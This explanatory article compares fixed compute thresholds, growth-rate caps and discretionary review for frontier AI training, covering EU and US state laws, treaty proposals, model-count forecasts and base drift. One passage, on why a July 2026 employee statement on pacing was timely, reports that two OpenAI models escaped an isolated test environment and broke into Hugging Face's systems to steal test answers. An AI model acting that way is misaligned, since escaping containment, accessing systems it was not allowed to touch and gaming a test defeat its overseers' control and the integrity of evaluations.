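# Growth-Rate Rules, Fixed Thresholds and Discretionary Review for Frontier AI Compute

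## What is frontier AI compute, and what are the three ways to limit it?

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, though the word can also mean the stock of chips that can do this work. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the companies that train them. In late 2026 those companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their models have used rapidly growing amounts of compute, and governments, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about whether and how to limit that growth. Lawmakers could set a fixed threshold, cap the yearly increase, or have an authority decide case by case.

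### Chips, operations and powers of ten

The work happens on AI chips, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP.

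People write training totals as powers of ten because the full numbers are so long. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the total by ten, which is an increase of one order of magnitude (OOM). OOMs are convenient for measuring growth because yearly figures can be added, while percentages have to be compounded. Growth of 0.2 OOM a year is about 58% a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58) and adds up to exactly one OOM in five years.

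Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and each sustains 10^15 FLOP per second, which is roughly right for a recent chip. Together they perform 10^20 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes them a million seconds, or about twelve days.

Training is the process in which a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, takes a little compute for every question a user asks. The same chips can do either job. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Within research and development, the final training runs used less than half of the compute in 2024, and experiments used most of the rest.

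### What a limit can apply to

Regulators favour compute as a target over data or algorithms because it is hard to hide. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that nobody can acquire or use that many without being noticed. The supply chain is also narrow. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most complex machines used in the process.

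A limit has to apply to some quantity, usually the size of one training run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok-3 at about 4.6 × 10^26. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports a New York Times estimate from October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27, against 1.8 × 10^19 for GPT-1 in 2018. Not all frontier models need runs that large. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed Anthropic's disclosure that most of its models this year took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later stages of training. A reply noted that, since the disclosure covers only "most" models, the largest Claude models may have used more.

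A limit could instead cover everything a company computes in a year. Because companies use a mix of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. By this measure, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. At the round speed used above, these chips would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for some fifty runs of 10^27. A cap on single runs would therefore not restrict most of OpenAI's computing, while a cap on the yearly total would still let the company use much of that total on one very large run. A company-wide cap would also have to count the computing a company uses rather than the hardware it owns, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud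 providers.

The broadest way to limit compute is to limit the stock of chips in a country or the world. US export controls on chips for China already work at this level. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A limit on the world's stock would affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest goes to uses such as recommendation systems, image generation and smaller language models.

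### How fast compute is growing

These quantities grow at different speeds. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) has the most recent trend lines, and the institute's other work covers the stock of chips and the capacity of the one company that has disclosed it over time.

| Quantity | Growth per year | In OOM per year | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute of the largest language-model training runs | 5× | 0.7 | since 2020 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
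| Compute of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.4 | since 2024 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| World stock of AI compute | about 3× | 0.5 | 2025 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4× | 0.6 | 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

The figure for training runs matters most for proposals about the frontier, but it is also the least certain. Epoch AI gives a range of 4× to 6×, and it has little data on closed models (those whose details are kept private) after early 2025. The few later numbers don't fit well with a fivefold trend. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the New York Times is right about GPT-6 Astra, the largest publicly known run has only about doubled in more than a year. Either growth has slowed or someone has done larger runs privately, and outsiders can't tell which.

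Growth in AI computing capacity has slowed from its peak. Emberson reported in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge in buying after ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* now reports growth of 2.6× in a year.

Training runs can't grow faster than the chip supply forever. Epoch AI's newsletter describes a case in which two companies hold a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Within five years they hold about 80%, and after that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. A rule limiting frontier companies to 3× growth a year, for example, would therefore sharply restrict them in 2026 but might restrict nobody by the early 2030s.

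### The three designs

Let C(t) stand for whichever quantity the limit covers, in year t. Under a **fixed threshold** the rule is

C(t) ≤ K

where K is an absolute amount, such as 10^28 FLOP, that stays put until someone changes it.

Under a **growth-rate rule** the permitted amount rises on a schedule:

C(t) ≤ C0 × (1 + g)^t

C0 is the base, the starting amount on a stated date, and g is the permitted yearly growth. With a base of 10^27 FLOP and g = 0.58, the limit is 1.58 × 10^27 after one year and about 10^28 after five. If g is zero, the formula gives a fixed threshold with K = C0, so choosing between the two designs means deciding whether to commit in advance to a rising limit.

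Whether a fixed threshold or a growth-rate rule is stricter depends on the date. If the largest run today is 10^27 FLOP and such runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a fixed threshold of 10^28 has no effect for about 17 months and then stops growth completely. The growth-rate rule just described binds at once. After three years it permits about 4 × 10^27, roughly a thirtieth of the 1.25 × 10^29 that the unrestrained trend would have reached. After year five, however, it permits more than the fixed threshold does, and the gap widens every year.

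**Discretionary review** has no such formula. A reviewer decides whether to permit C(t) based on the evidence in each case, such as tests of earlier models or the company's security, so two runs of the same size can get different answers. Heim and colleagues describe a speculative technical version in which several parties hold cryptographic keys to a shared "start switch" and a risky training run needs their votes. They compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2026, US officials exercised a looser form of discretion when they held up the release of individual models under few published rules. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. Those officials were ruling on finished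 models rather than on whether to allow the compute to train them.

### Triggers and ceilings

One kind of threshold, a trigger, starts duties such as reporting or testing when a developer crosses it. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Developers of general-purpose models can legally exceed it, but they take on extra obligations when they do. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were above the threshold, and their developers continued to train and sell them.

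A ceiling is a limit that no one is allowed to exceed. For example, if a treaty forbade any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a company planning a larger run would have to cancel it.

Most of the compute numbers now in law are triggers, while most proposals for limiting growth are ceilings, so many comparisons between them are unfair. A trigger set too low creates unnecessary paperwork for a few harmless models, while a ceiling set too low prevents someone from building a model. People can therefore reasonably accept a crude number as a trigger but reject the same number as a ceiling. Any of the designs can serve either purpose. For example, a legislature could let the trigger for testing rise by a set percentage each year, or have a trigger open a discretionary review.

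### Why the choice is live

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability is developed. The blogger Zvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would require.

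The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not name a tool. The word "compute" doesn't appear in the statement. A limit on compute is one of several possible tools, and the signatories haven't endorsed it.

A launch-day copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. About 267 signed anonymously. Gottheimer (2026), a US congressman who backed the statement in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, reports that the total had passed 1,300 a week later. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Signers are still a minority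 of staff, at about 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google DeepMind, according to figures that Zvi quotes.

The signers agree on little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer that companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the wording understates the danger.

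The timing was due in good part to an accident. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

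### Four tests for a limit

Four tests help in choosing among the designs. The first is robustness, or whether the limit keeps its meaning as technology changes. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and Anthropic's disclosure about its smaller runs is an early sign of this problem for any rule that counts FLOP. The second is gaming, or whether a company can obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, for instance by shifting work from training to an activity the rule doesn't cover.

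A limit is enforceable if an authority can detect a breach and act on it. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring training compute from a model's benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A growth-rate rule of 0.2 OOM lets compute grow by a factor of only 1.58 in a year, so these estimates could not distinguish an honest company from one that was a full year ahead of its allowance. An enforcer would need the company's records or access to its data centers.

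Credibility is the degree to which those under a rule expect the authority to apply it as announced. OpenAI's safety policy has a top risk tier, "critical", and the company has promised to halt development of any system that reaches it until stronger safeguards exist. Nolan reports that several outside experts think the Hugging Face breach may have reached that tier, and that OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. OpenAI paused some training, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the pledge influenced that decision.

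## Which fixed thresholds exist, and how do they age?

The European Union and three US states have written fixed compute thresholds into law. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois are 10^26 FLOP. All four are triggers, but researchers have also proposed ceilings, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", chiefly models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Regulators use compute as a proxy and presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official text of the law as of 27 July 2026.

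According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. These duties also apply to open-source developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

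A developer can contest the classification. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will. Developers plan the size of a run in advance, so the two weeks can start before training has finished, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). With the notification, the developer may submit evidence that its model lacks frontier capabilities or poses no systemic risk for another reason. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

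The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence. In effect, the EU combines a fixed threshold with discretionary review of models above and below it.

### The American 10^26

The American figure first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but state lawmakers kept using its number. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the state and federal figures match.

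California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good outputs). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold.

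The company's obligations then depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally.

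The second condition in the first version of New York's RAISE Act was that a developer had spent more than $5 million on the compute for one model and more than $100 million overall. An amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Large developers must also register with a new state office and pay for its work. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

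Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law keeps the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and adds an annual independent audit for large developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the first in US law.

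| Law | Compute trigger | Second condition | Main duties | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none, but the developer can rebut | testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | safety framework, incident reports in 15 days | January 2026 |
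| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | as in California | safety framework, incident reports in 72 hours, registration | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | as in California | safety framework, incident reports in 72 hours, audits | January 2027 |

The revenue test spares small companies, but it measures sales rather than danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no products could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and owe only the lighter duties. In New York it would risk little by neglecting even those, because the fines for missing documents and late incident reports apply only to large developers.

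### Two proposed ceilings

The lowest of the prominent proposals is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models, since developers have openly released many of them and cannot recall them. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval, and smaller runs would not. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, about the most the treaty would leave unmonitored, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

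Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, to leave a margin against algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly a thousand times the proposed limit if the New York Times estimate is right. They also propose a ban on research into better training methods, which would slow the limit's ageing. As a precedent for a limit below current levels, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

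The treaty's thresholds could rise or fall. A technical body would propose changes, and the United States and China would each hold a veto. If delay posed a security risk, the head of that body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. The technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

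In 2025, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, proposed a much higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP on training. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* also propose a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model, which is the speed of the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier. That cluster would take about four months to perform 10^27 FLOP. Developers would have to register any run above 10^25 FLOP. An international agency could later lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety.

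Aguirre counts compute more broadly than most. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the small model's total includes the compute used to train the larger one. But he leaves out trial models that people have examined and discarded.

When Aguirre published his proposal, the largest publicly known training run was Grok-3, at a little under half his ceiling. GPT-6 Astra has since nearly reached that ceiling. MIRI's threshold would have forced cuts from the first day, while Aguirre's would have changed little at first but would now be about to limit new runs.

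### A forecast to 2028

A fixed compute threshold ages in two ways. Developers use more compute each year, so more models pass it, including many well behind the frontier. Epoch AI's database held four models above 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and about 30 by April 2025. Better methods also let developers build capable models without reaching the threshold.

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the first effect in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They expect the total compute used for AI worldwide to grow about 4.1× a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4× and a historical trend of 6.3×. They admit that the weights are subjective. They then assume that 40% of the total will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

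Kumar and Manning then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, using data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023. In a typical year, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next factor of ten used about 9%. The largest run used between a tenth and a half of the total, and their forecast varied this share from 5% to 50%. Their program, which they ran 1,000 times, fills each size band with randomly drawn models until the band's compute runs out, then counts the models above each threshold.

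The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first two rows are running totals at the end of each year. The last row counts only new models in that year.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
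| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The total number of models above each fixed threshold grows by a larger amount every year. In the median projection, 22 models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A threshold set relative to the largest training run covers about 15 new models every year.

That stable count follows largely from the forecast's method. If the largest run takes a given share of all training compute, and models near it in size take 90%, then the number of such models depends on those shares, not on total compute. The forecast holds the shares roughly constant, so the count stays roughly constant too. Past counts give this some independent support. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest varied widely without rising steadily, from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

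Kumar and Manning checked the model by "predicting" 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% range. This is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data from those years. They also warn that Epoch AI's database leaves out obscure models, so the medians are probably too low, particularly for thresholds far below the frontier. The legal count will also differ from theirs. For example, the EU ignores models not offered in Europe, but it may treat a company that heavily modifies someone else's model as a developer in its own right.

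### How the forecast compares with 2026

Early evidence on the EU's threshold fits the forecast well. Epoch AI counted 33 models in mid-2025, about halfway between the forecast's figures for the end of 2024 (23) and the end of 2025 (45). Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The forecast has 32 doing so during 2026.

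Fewer models have probably crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold than Kumar and Manning expected. In mid-2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number at "only a handful", with about 30 projected by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median path had about 15 by mid-2026. Companies may be training fewer very large models than the trend implied, or they may have stopped publishing the details. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP suggests the first explanation is at least partly right.

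If that disclosure is accurate, most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, a leading company, are not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic still has to comply with the law if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but it must publish transparency reports only for models above it. The same limit would apply in New York. A threshold can thus become too low for one purpose and too high for another within about a year.

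### Who can change the numbers

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, citing algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without reopening the rest of the law. Governments have pressed it to act since at least July 2025, when France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April it still had not committed to an update, and the threshold in the official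 text of 27 July is still 10^25.

The two kinds of ageing call for opposite corrections. A lobbying paper in the German Bundestag's public lobby register proposes raising the threshold to 10^26 because the current figure catches less capable models than lawmakers intended. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that DeepSeek's low training costs are a reason to lower it. Raising the threshold would exclude the less capable models that now exceed it, but it would also exclude more of the efficient ones.

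An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but an amendment removed it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. New York's new office will likewise recommend updates from 2028. It can add reporting requirements in the meantime, but the 10^26 figure is set in the statute.

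No one has yet adjusted any of these thresholds. The only one no longer in force is the 2023 federal trigger, which ended when President Trump revoked the entire executive order that contained it.

### Is a fixed number still worth having?

The best argument for a fixed number is that a developer knows before it starts training whether the rule applies. California's Department of Technology must consider this when it reviews the definitions, along with how simple they are and whether outsiders can check them. A number also leaves less room for dispute. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons without having to agree on which tests were dangerous.

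Fixed thresholds also tolerate measurement error better than growth-rate rules do. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, an estimate that is off by a factor of two, about the average error in Epoch AI's test, is still enough to correctly classify a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. An error of that size could misclassify only models near the threshold.

Kumar and Manning treat compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection, and under the EU system a company with a harmless model can argue for an exemption. A ceiling on compute has no second stage of review unless its drafters add one.

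Models that cross the threshold still need someone to review them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Under the median forecast, that is about two models per employee at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028 if the unit doesn't grow. Some of those models will be old or obscure and need little attention, but staff will have to work out which ones.

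Whether the rising count is a defect depends on why the models are dangerous. If a model is risky because it is ahead of other models and nobody has yet learned to defend against what it can do, the threshold should move with the frontier, and it should not cover most of the 165 models forecast for 2028. If a model is risky because it can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, even if other models can do the same, then a model that deserved scrutiny in 2025 will still deserve it in 2028, and there will be more such models. Kumar and Manning leave this question open. They suggest governments could either exempt some models or hire more regulators and lighten the duties for less risky models.

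## How would a cap on the rate of growth work?

A growth-rate rule avoids one way that fixed thresholds become outdated, because lawmakers don't need to revise it whenever training runs get larger. None of the compute laws now in force uses such a rule, although the idea predates them.

### OpenAI's two statements

The idea of a cap on growth appears in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI suggested that at some point outsiders might need to review new systems before training starts, and the leading developers might need to agree on how fast the compute used to create new models could grow.

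Three months later, the company's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a different limit in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which deals with AI far more capable than AGI. Developers could agree to hold the growth of AI capability at the frontier to a certain rate per year. A new international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would back the agreement. The new body would inspect and audit projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Projects below the threshold would need no licence.

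A cap on compute growth limits something inspectors can count, but developers can still speed up progress by finding better methods. A cap on capability growth would cover better methods too, but everyone would have to agree on a numerical measure of capability, and developers could apply it to a model only after training. OpenAI did not specify a rate, base or penalty for either version. An agreement among only the most advanced developers would let other companies grow at any speed until they caught up, so it would need a way of adding them once they did.

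OpenAI has since come closer to the situation it described. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Next Web reported Jakub Pachocki's view that same month under the headline *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

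### A schedule up to 2050

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 until 2050. The author took the rate from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and offered it as a target rather than a policy. It was modeled on the goal of limiting global warming to 2 °C, which governments could share while disagreeing about how to reach it.

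The limit follows a formula:

log10 F = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

F is the most FLOP that anyone may have used to train a model in that year. At the start of 2022 the last term is zero, so the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the author's approximate figure for the largest runs at the time. Each year adds 0.2 to the exponent, so the limit grows by 58% a year, doubling every 18 months and increasing a hundredfold every decade. Training runs were growing by about half an order of magnitude a year when the author wrote, so the target would have spread ten years of growth at that rate over 25 years.

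| 1 January | Limit (FLOP) | What else has this size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 10^24 | MIRI's proposed ceiling |
| 2027 | 10^25 | the EU's trigger |
| 2032 | 10^26 | the trigger in California, New York and Illinois |
| 2037 | 10^27 | Aguirre's proposed ceiling and, nearly, GPT-6 Astra |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^29 | a little more than unrestrained growth might reach by 2030 |

If the world had kept to this schedule, no model would yet have crossed the EU's trigger. The comparison in the last row comes from Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. Fourfold growth each year would take training runs to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of this decade, and Epoch AI estimates that a single national project could reach that size by the end of 2027. Under the 0.2 OOM schedule, training runs would reach it in 2049.

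The author deliberately gave no single reason for choosing 0.2, so that people with different reasons could support it. The post notes that training runs grew at about this rate before 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep learning boom. The rate is also slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the price of computing falls at that pace, a developer with a flat budget gets about 41% more compute each year, and a 58% limit would let it also raise its spending by about 12% a year. One commenter favored a limit slightly above hardware growth, arguing that a slower one would leave ever more spare compute that someone could use to leap ahead.

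### What the schedule counts

The target is again deliberately vague about how to measure a training run. The author suggests an "effective training footprint" as a likely measure, starting from the FLOP used in training. If a developer builds on an existing model, the new model's footprint includes the old one's. If a developer combines several models into one system, their footprints add up. If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses it goes up by the same factor.

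That last adjustment turns a cap on physical compute into a cap on effective compute, which brings it close to the capability limit that OpenAI described in May 2023. It also makes the rule much stricter. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the schedule permits from May 2024 onward if only physical operations count. If its training methods were ten times as efficient as those of 2022, its effective compute would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek would have to wait until May 2029. If methods improve by more than 58% a year, the limit on physical compute falls every year.

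Someone would have to set the factor, though, and decide which innovations are "major". Many small improvements could add up to a large one even if none were big enough to trigger an adjustment.

### Why GPT-4 would have waited until 2029

The author put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The logarithm of that number is about 25.45, which is 1.45 above the base. At 0.2 a year, the limit takes about 7.2 years to rise that far. Starting from the beginning of 2022, it would reach GPT-4's level in the spring of 2029, and the author gives the exact date as 29 March.

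This date depends heavily on the compute estimate. Under Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10^25, OpenAI could have released GPT-4 in mid-2028, nine months sooner. The slower the permitted growth, the more an error in the estimate shifts the date. Here, a tenfold error shifts it by five years, and an error of a factor of 2.2, the average in Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method, shifts it by about 20 months.

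For any developer already above the line, a growth-rate rule works as a pause followed by slow growth. The author was happy with that, arguing that an economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of ChatGPT, so a few years without larger models would do little harm.

### Why the base is in the past

Starting the schedule on the day governments agreed to it would have given anyone who wanted a looser limit a reason to delay the agreement.

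Suppose the frontier grows by 0.5 OOM a year, the cap permits 0.2 OOM a year, and the base is the frontier on signing day. Signing a year later raises the base by 0.5 OOM but gives up 0.2 OOM of permitted growth, so every later limit is 0.3 OOM higher, or about twice as high. If the frontier grows by 0.7 OOM a year, Epoch AI's current estimate for the largest language models, a year's delay makes every later limit about three times as high. The author chose 1 January 2022 as the base date, which stalling could not change.

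A commenter argued that the ceiling should start at the existing frontier, because a base before GPT-4 would force every company and country without such a model to accept second-class status until 2029. The formula, read literally, forbids GPT-4 itself, but the author called the effect a moratorium on models exceeding GPT-4, which suggests that OpenAI would have kept it. Someone replied that the nuclear non-proliferation system also let some countries keep the weapons they had. The commenter answered that those countries could threaten the others with embargo or invasion, while OpenAI couldn't threaten anyone.

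I think it's fair to call this objection much stronger today than it was in 2023.

GPT-6 Astra is about a hundred times over the schedule's limit for the end of 2026, so a government that adopted the 2022 base now would stop all larger runs until 2037. Setting the base on the day talks open would avoid a halt that long and still remove the reward for prolonging the talks. Companies that saw the talks coming would have a reason to rush a large run, but they would have months rather than years to do it.

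### The planned path or last year's figure

The base raises a second problem once the rule is running. Each year the authority has to work out the new limit, and it can count from the original plan or from what developers actually did:

planned path: limit(t) = C0 × (1 + g)^t

last year's figure: limit(t) = C(t−1) × (1 + g)

The two formulas give the same answer as long as everyone uses exactly the permitted amount. Suppose the base is 1 unit of compute and the rule permits a doubling each year, so the plan for years 1 to 3 is 2, 4 and 8 units. The table shows what happens if a company uses less than planned in year 1 and then uses its full allowance.

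| What happens in year 1 | Rule counts from | Limit in year 2 | Limit in year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company uses 3 units | planned path | 4 | 8 |
| Company uses 3 units | last year's figure | 6 | 12 |
| Company uses 1 unit | planned path | 4 | 8 |
| Company uses 1 unit | last year's figure | 2 | 4 |

If the company uses 3 units in year 1, a cap based on the planned path lets it grow by only a third in year 2, to 4 units, which puts it back on schedule. A cap based on the previous year's use starts from the 3 units instead, so the limit is 50% above the plan in year 2 and every later year. This permanent shift is called base drift, and central banks ran into it when they set yearly growth targets for the money supply.

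Base drift can happen without cheating. If an authority overestimates last year's compute by 50%, it sets this year's limit 50% too high. Suppose its estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.2, its errors are independent from year to year, and developers use their full allowance. After nine years, the limit would typically differ from the plan by a factor of about ten, in either direction. If the limits instead follow a path set in advance, a bad estimate can still hide a breach or suggest a false one, but it doesn't change the next year's limit.

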